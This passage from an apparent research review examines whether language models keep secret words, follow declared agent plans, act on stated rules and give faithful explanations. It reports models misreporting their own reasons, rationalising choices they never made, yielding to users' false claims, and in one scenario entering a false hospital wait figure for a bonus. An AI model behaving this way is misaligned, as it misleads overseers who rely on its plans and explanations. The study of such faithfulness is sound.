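| Visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| Private notes, which the model updates when it chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, updated after every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
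| All earlier hidden reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |

The existing memory systems hardly helped because they store and retrieve what the participants have said, and nobody had said the secret word. The private notes are a short text, hidden from the user, that the system puts back into the model's context at each turn. The figures are for the version in which the model rewrites the whole text at each update. With GPT-OSS 120B, Baldelli and colleagues also split the games after two, six or eight turns, and the results were similar.

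Without notes, the larger GPT-OSS model often answered yes to several words, while the smaller one tended to answer no to every word, including the one it had revealed in another branch. The yes-or-no format gave the models no way to say that they had no word. When Baldelli and colleagues suggested this possibility to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ordinary chats, all three agreed that they had none. The question was leading, so their agreement is weak evidence that they could have detected the problem themselves.

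Notes did not always work. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of the time with notes updated after every turn, but Qwen3 32B passed only 18%. Qwen3 32B often named the illness during the conversation, which counts as a failure even if its answers are consistent.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a host relying only on the visible conversation cannot both leave more than one secret word possible and answer consistently. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the game so far and the player guesses N. The right answer is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle", but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the host must give the same answer for both.

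The argument works if either word could be the secret, but not if the host always picks "planet". Such a host needs no memory, because it can choose the same word again at every turn, and a player who doesn't know its habit still can't tell which word it has in mind. The models do have such habits, and GPT-OSS 120B picked "planet" far more often than any other word. In principle, a model could therefore pass the branching test through a common cause, a stable preference for one word, without keeping anything from the first turn. The low scores show that the models' preferences were not stable enough for this.

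The failures are good evidence that the models had no lasting commitment to a word, but little evidence about whether they had one in their activations at the moment they claimed to. A model can settle on something before writing it, as some models do with the rhyme for a line of verse. But the next guess changes the text the model is processing, and if the system has discarded the hidden reasoning, only the visible text and the network determine the activations. A word that exists only in the activations may therefore not persist after the next guess.

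The same doubt applies to a hiring model that announces that it has settled on its criteria but doesn't write them down.

The private notes hide the secret word from the user, but the model reads them as text at every turn, as it would a visible plan. Baldelli and colleagues found a large difference between games with and without them, which suggests that the word in the notes constrains the model's answers. A stricter test would change "planet" to "puzzle" in the notes before the first guess and check whether the model's answers and the word it finally reveals change too.

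## Agents that declare a plan and then act

An agent usually works in settings where nobody can list every situation it might face, as an experimenter can from the rules of a game. A program gives the model a task and a set of permitted actions. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches the action limit. In *ReAct*, a common version, the model writes a little reasoning before each action.

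An agent asked to put a clean mug in the coffee machine might plan to fetch a mug from the countertop, wash it in the sink and carry it to the machine. If it then sees a mug in the sink, it has a good reason to skip the countertop, but it couldn't have known this when it wrote the plan. A test of whether agents follow their plans has to separate such departures from those that nothing in the environment explains.

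Agents in these experiments write their plans after reading the task. By then a model may already favour a method, and the plan may only justify it, so agreement between plan and actions is weak evidence about whether the plan is a rationalisation. The experiments are better suited to testing whether the plan constrains the agent's actions, because the agent writes it before making most of its observations and then has many chances to depart from it.

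### A plan in the context and a plan in the program

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four sets of tasks. The tasks involve acting in a simulated household (ALFWorld), using websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing real faults in published software (SWE-bench Verified).

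The models could choose among four types of plan. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps. A *sequential* plan is also a list of steps, but the agent may revise the remaining ones after each result. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller steps. A *search* plan sets out several alternative routes.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it used the ReAct loop without declaring a plan. In the second, it chose a plan type and wrote a plan, which stayed in its context, but it worked in the same loop and was free to depart from the plan. In the third, it declared a plan type, and a program built for that type controlled the order of work. For a hierarchical plan, the program gave the subgoals to separate "workers" and combined their results.

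Oota and colleagues used a set of matching rules to score whether agents in the second condition followed the order of their plans. A run passes only if every step that the rules can score occurs in the declared order, though the agent may do other things in between. In one of their examples, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It visited two countertops before finding a mug and then did the rest as planned. The extra visit doesn't count against it. An agent that found a mug in the sink and skipped the countertop would fail.

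The table shows the share of runs that kept the declared order.

| | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 1,341 | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 204 | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The study's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for three of the benchmarks. The range excludes WebArena, where the agents did best, and Gemma 4's 12.1% on SWE-bench falls below it. For WebArena, the study's discussion gives 65.6 to 69.1%, with plans averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but its table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, so these figures need some caution.

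### Longer plans and stricter tests

Agents followed their planned order less often when their plans were longer. On ALFWorld, they followed it in 37 to 50% of runs with four or five planned steps, in 5 to 21% with six or seven, and almost never with more.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, longer plans would score lower even if the agents were equally reliable at every step. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 kept the planned order in 31.5% of runs with four or five steps. If each step had the same independent chance of staying in order, that chance would be about 77%. At that rate, Qwen3.6 would keep the order in about 19% of runs with six or seven steps and 10% of runs with eight to ten, close to the measured 17.9% and 8.6%. These results give no sign that Qwen3.6 becomes less likely to follow its plan as a Mind2Web run goes on.

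The same calculation fails for Gemma 4 on ALFWorld. The model kept the order in 49.6% of runs with four or five steps, which predicts about 36% for six or seven, but the measured figure was 4.8%. The type of plan may explain this. Gemma 4 kept the order in 49.4% of runs with sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, but in only 0.8% of runs with hierarchical plans, which averaged ten. Every run also had a limit of 24 actions, so an agent with a long plan could reach the limit while still following it.

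The scoring rule suits some types of plan better than others. A model that declares a sequential plan has announced that it may change the later steps, but it fails the test if it does. DeepSeek-V4 chose this type for most ALFWorld tasks. Search plans can include steps that the agent has no reason to carry out. One in the study had a route for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop, and an agent that found the tomato in the fridge would not need the second route. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that search plans aren't directly comparable with ordered ones.

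People also find it hard to judge whether an agent has preserved its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, with a kappa of 0.35. The matching rules agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules have no systematic bias, but the annotators disagreed so often that the percentages in the table can only be rough.

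### What enforcement changes

These are DeepSeek-V4's success rates. In the last column, the program applied one type of plan to every task, and the figure is for whichever type worked best.

| | No declared plan | Plan in the context | Declared type enforced | Best single type enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
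| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |

The first two columns compare success rates with and without a plan in the context. The rates differed by less than five percentage points for all three models on all four benchmarks. The plan may still have changed what the agents did, because different actions can succeed equally often. Replacing the plan with a contrary one would help test this, much as *Project Ariadne* (2026) does with single steps of an agent's reasoning.

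Oota and colleagues emphasise that success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. The 48% is for runs with a plan in the context, and the 92% is for runs that used search plans for every task, a type the model usually didn't choose. Enforcing the type the model itself declared raised success to 72%. On WebArena, enforcing the declared type made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V4.

Search also has an advantage unrelated to keeping to a plan, because the program tries about three routes per task, starting afresh each time, and a model judge picks the best attempt. When Oota and colleagues gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, still far below search's 91.8%. On SWE-bench, the agent without a plan did slightly better than search when given three attempts and the judge.

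The programs that enforce a plan keep its steps in order, but they also divide up the work and often call the model more times. The gains therefore don't show that straying from their plans caused the agents in the second condition to fail. Those plans weren't obviously bad either. A model judge gave DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, as high as for any enforced type, although the agent solved fewer than half the tasks.

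The declared types seem to carry little information about the particular task. Oota and colleagues calculated the success rate expected if each model chose each type as often as before but assigned the types to tasks at random. For DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, this rate was 74.5%, slightly above the 72.1% from its actual choices. The actual choices were not significantly better than random assignment for any model or benchmark they tested.

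### Finishing a plan

Keeping steps in order is different from *adherence*, which is the share of still-needed steps that the agent completes. Oota and colleagues report adherence for runs in which the program enforces the order, so the adherence and order-keeping scores come from different runs.

On ALFWorld, the agents completed 86 to 93% of the steps in predefined plans and 79 to 85% of those in hierarchical plans. They finished the entire plan in 54 to 73% of tasks with predefined plans and 30 to 41% of tasks with hierarchical plans. All three models scored 100% with sequential plans, but this is weaker evidence of plan-following. The agent may revise the remaining steps after each result, and the judge is instructed to score it against the revised plan, so a step that the agent drops no longer counts.

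On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed two. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks but solved about 44% of all tasks. An agent can therefore follow the order of its plan, leave most of the steps undone and still solve the task.

### Plans that the developer wrote

A model may treat a plan given in its instructions differently from one it wrote itself. Liu and colleagues studied only the first kind, in 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the plan. The standard version is to find, reproduce, patch and validate. Since the developer wrote this plan, it can constrain the model but can't be a report of the model's intentions.

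They score compliance with three fractions. *Coverage* is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. *Order* is the largest share of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned sequence. *Fidelity* falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain. The overall score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

One of Oota and colleagues' example runs includes all four phases but tries to reproduce the fault before finding it. Its coverage is 1 and its order is 3/4, so with perfect fidelity it would score 0.91, but under their rule it would fail. Another run goes straight from finding the fault to patching it. Its coverage and order are both 1/2, so with perfect fidelity it would score 0.63.

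Scoring whole phases is also easier than judging whether an agent followed a detailed plan of its own. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by phase without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99.

Devstral-small usually went through the standard plan's phases in order but added others, such as running the software's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost none but often skipped phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

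Changing the plan gives better evidence that it constrains the agent. With no plan, Devstral-small still usually reproduced the fault, while GPT-5 mini often skipped that phase. When given a plan that omitted only that phase, both models reproduced the fault less consistently than with no plan, and they solved noticeably fewer problems than with the standard plan. The incomplete plan seems to have discouraged them from taking a useful step. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan, although DeepSeek-R1's malformed commands make its results hard to interpret.

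One version of the plan put patching the code before reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 often went directly to patching, but Devstral-small kept to its habit of reproducing the fault first. Its order score in successful runs was 0.75, compared with 0.99 when it received periodic reminders of the standard order. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 problems with the new order and 191 with the old one, but this small gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at problems whose outcome had been the same in repeated runs.

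Adding sensible steps to the plan didn't reliably help either. When the plan began with running existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems, perhaps because the long test results distracted it from the fault. An instruction to summarise the changes at the end had little effect on any model except DeepSeek-R1.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3, left it about the same for the other three models, and raised the success rate of all four. These results fit the idea that a plan loses influence as other text accumulates, which Mehta and Datta examined by deleting plans from the context. But repeating the plan also reminds the agent of the task, which could help even if the order of the steps didn't matter.

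Following the standard plan sometimes kept agents from solving a problem. In some of these cases, the plan led the model to write a faulty test for reproducing the error, and the model then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have seen the solution in training. They recommend using compliance with the plan as a signal for monitoring agents and advise against training agents simply to maximise it.

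The standard plan may also suit familiar problems best. On 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents often alternated between searching and patching without ever validating a patch.

Agreement with an assigned plan is most informative when the plan goes against the model's habits, as it did when an omission in the developer's plan made agents reproduce faults less often. A plan that the model writes for itself probably draws on the same habits as its actions, so the two could agree even if the model isn't following the plan. Such a plan may also give the model little information that it wouldn't have worked out anyway. That could be why self-written plans hardly changed success in Oota and colleagues' second condition, while removing the developer's plan lowered success for every model that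 Liu and colleagues tested.

### The announced next move

Agents appear far more consistent when the comparison covers a single action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. Under one set of instructions, the model had to think step by step, write its decision on a separate line, and then give the action in a format the game software could read. The decision line and the action differed in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

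Wang also tried to infer the decision from the reasoning with a program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". This method found the three models inconsistent in 26.4%, 22.0% and 33.3% of cases. The abstract's range of 22 to 26% omits DeepSeek. The program often picked the wrong action when the reasoning mentioned more than one, as when a player considers a call and then settles on a raise. It couldn't identify any conclusion for 24 to 56% of decisions.

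Wang attributes most of the higher figures to this scoring method. That is plausible, but the phrase search is meant to compare the reasoning with the action, while the other method compares the decision line with the action. Some of the mismatches could be real cases in which the reasoning favoured a call but the model then wrote "raise" in both the decision line and the action.

The low figures come from an easy test. The decision line and the action are in the same reply, and the model receives no new information between them, so it only has to repeat its decision. The choice may have been fixed much earlier in the reasoning, or before the reasoning began.

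Wang found a larger gap between the reasoning and the decision. The test uses two quantities. *Equity* is roughly the player's chance of winning the pot. *Pot odds* are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then contain:

pot odds = call / (pot + call)

With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40, so calling is worthwhile on average if the chance of winning (equity) is above 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its estimates of the pot odds and its equity, then a rule, then its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

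In one case, the model estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30, but then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" this threshold and called. Over 791 decisions, it chose the same action 60.6% of the time as a reference program that applied nearly the same rule to simulated equity. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model's estimates were plausible but its decision didn't follow from them, as in this example. Only 19% came from a badly wrong estimate of equity.

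In 97% of these misapplications, the rule called for a raise and the model did something more passive. Wang argues that a cautious judgement overrode the rule, since trouble with arithmetic alone would produce errors in both directions. This argument is weaker if the rule called for a raise in most hands, because the model would then have had few chances to err in the other direction. Still, equity was on average 0.22 above the threshold for raising, so most of these hands were not borderline.

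This plan was also assigned, because the instructions gave the model the exact rule to write down. Wang's test of whether supplying a rule helps is less convincing. Another set of instructions told the model to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the reference program required a raise when equity exceeded them by at least 0.05. A model that called with a strong hand could therefore follow its instructions and still be marked wrong, so the low scores under those instructions (49 to 55%) don't show that models fail to apply a rule they have been given.

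### Whole plans and single actions

Wang's results differ from Oota and colleagues' partly because Wang compares single actions and Oota and colleagues compare whole plans. If each announced action had a 1.8% chance of not being carried out, as in Wang's worst case, an agent would carry out all of a six-action plan about 90% of the time. Plan length alone therefore doesn't explain why agents kept the order in only 12 to 68% of runs. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 had an estimated 77% chance of keeping each planned step, compared with 98% or more for announced poker moves.

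Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what happens between the statement and the action. A poker player who writes "call" can always call, but an agent that plans to take a pillow from the sofa may find no pillow there, and by the sixth step it has read the results of at least five actions. Scoring also matters, because a program can check whether two poker moves match exactly but needs rules or a judge to decide whether going to a second countertop fits the plan.

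A supervisor can therefore rely more on an announcement made just before an action than on a plan approved at the start. Suppose a hiring agent plans to read five résumés, telephone each applicant's referee and then rank the applicants. If it writes "I will now reject applicant B" and acts in the same reply, it will very probably reject B. The plan it wrote before opening the first résumé is weaker evidence that it will telephone all five referees. But only the plan gives the employer time to object to the whole procedure.

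### Revision and abandonment

An agent *revises* its plan when it changes a step in response to something it learned but still pursues that step's purpose, for example by emailing a referee whose telephone number doesn't work. It *abandons* the plan if it telephones two referees and then starts ranking, even though nothing has made the other calls unnecessary. A strict rule about order treats both as failures.

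An agent may also get stuck. In the run with the tomato, the agent had to heat the tomato and throw it away. It found the tomato on the countertop and took it to the microwave, then repeatedly opened, closed and examined the microwave. After twenty actions, it hadn't reached the garbage can. It was still working on the plan, so it would be misleading to say the agent had abandoned it.

Asking the agent to write down each revision before acting on it makes it easier to tell whether it revised its plan or ignored it. But an agent that rewrites its plan before every step will always follow the latest version. An experimenter could therefore score the agent against both the first plan and the latest one, and report how often it revised. A high score against the latest plan would mean little if the agent had dropped almost all of the first.

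A written reason for the change isn't sufficient either, because it may be false. The reason Claude Haiku 4.5 gave for departing from its poker rule was false, since 0.42 was well above 0.30. The hiring agent might likewise write that the remaining referees are unlikely to add anything when it has no evidence of this.

An experimenter could test whether an observation prompted a revision by rerunning the task from the same point with a different observation. For example, the call to the referee's number could fail in some runs and go through in others. If the agent switches to email equally often in both cases, the failed call wasn't the reason, even if the agent's explanation cites it.

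## Reasons given before and after a decision

An experimenter can test whether a model's reasons depend on when it gives them by posing the same question twice, asking for the reasons first in one run and the decision first in the other. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) did this with 640 moral dilemmas and dozens of models. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it is about to kill one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The model must choose whom the car should save. It reads the whole dilemma before writing anything, so even the reasons it gives first are not task-blind.

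### Duties and outcomes

Samway and colleagues read roughly 100 responses and listed 16 reasons that models commonly gave. They classed eight as *consequentialist* (based on an act's outcome), such as saving the most lives or saving the person with the most to contribute. The other eight were *deontological* (based on a duty or rule), such as treating everyone as equals or protecting the vulnerable. A model judge then listed the reasons in each response in order of relevance, and a reason in second place counted half as much as one in first. The score is the share of outcome-based reasons minus the share of duty-based reasons, so it runs from −1 (all duty) to 1 (all outcome).

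| | Decision first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Score over all dilemmas | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Dilemmas about age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Dilemmas about fitness | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| Dilemmas about social status | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Dilemmas about gender | −0.003 | −0.143 |

Models gave more duty-based reasons and fewer outcome-based reasons before a decision than after it. The difference is 8.7 times its standard error (t = −8.7), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the abstract overstates the result when it describes reasoning before the decision as favouring duty. Outcome-based reasons were still slightly more common at that stage on average, and duty-based reasons were more common only in the dilemmas about gender and social status.

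Order alone may not explain the shift either. Models trained to reason before answering also write their reasons first, yet in five of six pairs the model with this training gave more outcome-based reasons than a similar model without it. The reasoning-first and decision-first prompts also differed in wording. Models kept writing the "Scratchpad" section first even when told to put the decision first, so Samway and colleagues changed its heading to "Reasoning" for the decision-first runs.

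The judge's classifications are another source of uncertainty. Two graduate students checked a sample, but only from responses that gave the reasons before the decision. One example, a choice between saving five men and five homeless people, shows how hard the classification can be. The model reasoned that it might be slightly better to save the group of higher social standing, then saved the homeless people. The judge listed saving the underprivileged among the model's reasons, although the text leans the other way. The example also shows that a model can decide against the reasons it has just given.

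### Different choices call for different reasons

The order also changed the models' decisions. When one group was larger, they chose to save it about 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% of the time if they decided first. This makes the shift in reasons harder to interpret, because the two sets of reasons partly explain different choices.

Suppose the car can save one doctor or five criminals. A model that decides first may save the doctor and cite her future contribution to society, which counts as a reason based on outcomes. A model that reasons first may instead save the criminals on the grounds that every life has equal value, which counts as one based on duty. In both cases, the reason supports the choice.

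A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of a model's reasons are outcome-based when it saves the individual and 50% when it saves the group, whether it gives them before or after deciding. If it saves the group 64% of the time, 61% of its reasons will be outcome-based, for a score of 0.22. If it saves the group 79% of the time, the share falls to 56% and the score to 0.13. This drop of 0.09 is half the shift that Samway and colleagues found, although the model hasn't changed how it justifies either choice.

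The distortion could also run in the opposite direction, making the measured shift too small. Saving five people because five is more than one is an outcome-based reason, so models that save the larger group more often might give more reasons of that kind. Comparing only the dilemmas on which a model made the same choice in both orders would help settle this, but Samway and colleagues don't report that comparison.

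The researchers suggest that a model that decides first relies on associations from its training, such as those between groups of people and their worth, and then looks for outcomes that justify its choice. They note that how often models saved the larger group correlated more strongly with the reasons they gave before deciding than with those they gave afterwards. Models that often appealed to equality, for instance, also tended to save more people. The researchers think reasoning before the decision is therefore more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. The correlation compares models' averages, so it can't show that a particular reason led to a particular choice. A model could also settle on an answer first and then write reasons to fit it before stating the answer.

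The models chose differently when they wrote their reasons first, which is better evidence that the reasons constrained their decisions. But the difference could come from the content of the reasoning or just from the extra text, which gives a model more computation before it answers.

### Deliberating before acting

A later experiment included a control for the extra text. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models act on their own moral judgement in 248 scenarios where breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus that pays for three jobs if its average emergency wait is below thirty minutes. The real average is thirty-eight. The model can enter the true figure, enter twenty-nine, or ask for an extension.

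The model received each scenario in two separate conversations. In one, it played Dana, the employee who had to enter the figure, and replied with only the letter of an option. In the other, it read about Dana in the third person and said which option was right. It couldn't see this judgement when it acted as Dana. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered twenty-nine instead in 20 of 32 runs.

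Reblitz-Richardson then focused on 136 scenarios in which the model's actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgement. OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong in 19% of them, compared with 10% in versions without the incentive and 58% when the instructions ordered the wrong action. Because the scenarios were selected partly for the model's behaviour, the 19% is not an estimate of how often it would act this way in general. The incentive's effect on the model's majority choice is uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 19 percentage points, but its effect on the probabilities the model assigned to the options is clearer.

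In a further condition, the model reasoned about what was at stake before it acted. In the control condition, it did a non-moral task of the same length instead. If extra text were all that mattered, both should have had the same effect. Reasoning about the stakes reduced the wrong choices more than the control did, whether or not the incentive was present. This happened in OLMo-3 and in Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that had acted against their judgement. (Three others showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. One of them, Tulu 3, began from the same weights as Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference between those two came from later training.)

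What the model reasoned about therefore made a difference, which Samway and colleagues' comparison couldn't establish. However, the model had also reasoned before giving the judgement used as the standard. Letting it reason before acting made the two procedures more alike, which alone could bring the answers closer together. The standard was also unstable, since OLMo-3 changed its judgement on 30% of the scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson paraphrased them.

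Deliberation may also have moved the models towards the rule in the scenario rather than towards a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with cases in which obeying a written requirement for approval would harm someone absent. Deliberation still moved OLMo-3 and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards the rule. The effect in Llama-3.1-8B was about a seventh as large as before, and the model moved towards contacting the person who could give approval. A hiring agent with an unfair written rule might likewise apply it more consistently after deliberating.

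### Explaining a choice the model did not make

When a model explains a decision it has already made, that decision is part of its context. If someone misstates the decision, the model may explain one it did not make. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by adapting the choice-blindness experiment, in which people gave reasons for choosing photographs they had not picked.

Fifteen models each chose the better reply in each of 200 pairs of AI assistant replies and gave reasons. The next message said they had chosen the other reply, as in "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0%.

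DeepSeek-V3, one of the models, caught 99 of 100 such statements in a pilot. In a case it missed, it had first rejected Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it called the same reply "focused, clear, and relevant". Its new explanation rationalised a choice it hadn't made, even though the old explanation was still in its context.

Wu also ran a version with people, who missed 91% of the swaps. The comparison favours the models, because the people had no record of their original choice on the screen. A model can catch a swap by reading what it wrote, which requires no memory of how it decided.

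Wu had the models give only a letter in the first round to see how much they relied on their earlier reasons. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still caught nearly all of them. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate changed most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract's claim that blindness surges "from near-zero to over 50%" is accurate for DeepSeek-R1 but not for the models as a group.

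Even the single letter contradicted the false statement, so a model that accepted the statement had either failed to check its answer or gone along with the user. Models readily go along with users. When Wu correctly stated which reply they had chosen but said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider, the thirteen models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. Some models may also have taken the calm false statement as a request to argue for A. Accepting it therefore doesn't prove that a model was mistaken about its own choice, but it does mean that the explanation was not a report of why the model had chosen as it did.

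Wu adds that models were easier to mislead when their original preference was weak. But a preference counted as weak if it disagreed with human annotators' choice, which is a poor measure of how firmly the model held it. If an employer asks "Why did you prefer applicant B?" after a model picked A, some of these models could still give a persuasive argument for B.

### Sticking to a visible answer

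A model can also give too much weight to an accurate record of its earlier choice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then answer again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also contain advice from a fictitious second model, along with an invented accuracy rating. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

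The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first.

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave the model no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it.

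Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. In another task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so its response still depended on the question. The test with invented cities addressed another explanation, that models give more weight to text in the context than to facts learned in training. The bias remained even though all the facts in that test were also in the context.

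The last row of the table suggests that the effect depends on whose answer the model is told it is seeing. When the prompt credited the visible answer to another model of similar size, seeing it no longer made Gemma 3 12B less likely to switch. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself. But this prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt included no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning by itself could have weakened the answer's influence. A stricter comparison would include the warning in both prompts.

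Criticism had the opposite effect, and the models overreacted to it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's reactions to opposing advice were on average 2.6 times as large as this rule prescribes. A drop of that size here would leave it only 37% confident, and it would switch. GPT-4o showed both tendencies strongly. With blank advice it changed a visible answer in 0.7% of cases and a hidden one in 35.2%, but with opposing advice it changed even a visible answer in 83.8%. Wu's models behaved similarly when they corrected a calm false statement but gave up the same choice under pressure.

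If ownership matters, a visible plan could constrain a model more when it is presented as the model's own than when the same words are attributed to someone else. An experimenter could test this by changing only the name of the plan's author. The existing result is about answers to factual questions, and plans may have a different effect because a plan is closer to an instruction than to a claim.

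### Explanations that improve predictions

So far, explanations given after a decision look unreliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that they are useful, judging them by whether they help someone predict the model's other decisions. Researchers call this measure *counterfactual simulatability*.

In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, reads the case and the answer, then the record of another patient that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer for this new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then gives its actual answer. If it had said that the first patient's age was decisive, for example, the predictor should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

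The researchers measure the benefit by *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Dividing by the possible improvement allows a fairer comparison between models that are easy to predict and those that are hard to predict.

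The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, with five predictors. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a normalised gain of 11 to 37%. The models gave their answer and explanation in random order, so these gains come from a mix of explanations written before and after the answer. A separate analysis would be needed to find out whether one order is better.

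Part of the remaining error came from the models' inconsistency, which limited the possible gain. This noise ceiling was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while their explanations produced gains of 36% and 35%. Most of the remaining error therefore has some other cause.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, explaining that when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

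Moral dilemmas were the worst area overall, with a gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. The reasons Samway and colleagues studied come from the same kind of dilemma, so they may be a poor guide to what the models would do in a slightly different case.

Most of the misleading explanations don't seem to come from attempts to hide social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, a difference in education made a misleading explanation more likely, by about 40% according to the text and 60% according to a figure caption. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. This is compatible with the hiring experiment in which models' reasons never mentioned race or gender, because a feature that changes few decisions can go unmentioned without making predictions much worse.

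### Why prediction does not establish cause

Each model answered the second question without its earlier explanation in the context, so the explanation couldn't have constrained the answer. The test therefore concerns the explanation only as a report, and even a useful explanation may not describe what caused the decision.

The researchers replaced some explanations with ones by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This second model had no access to the first model's activations, so it could only offer a plausible reason for the shared answer. For the GPT-5 family, models' own explanations gave a predictive gain of 35.9%, and the substitutes gave 31.7%. Models' own explanations had an advantage of between 1.7 and 4.3 points across the five families, and this consistency is evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes still provided roughly nine-tenths of the predictive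 value, although they could not have been reports of the first model's internal process.

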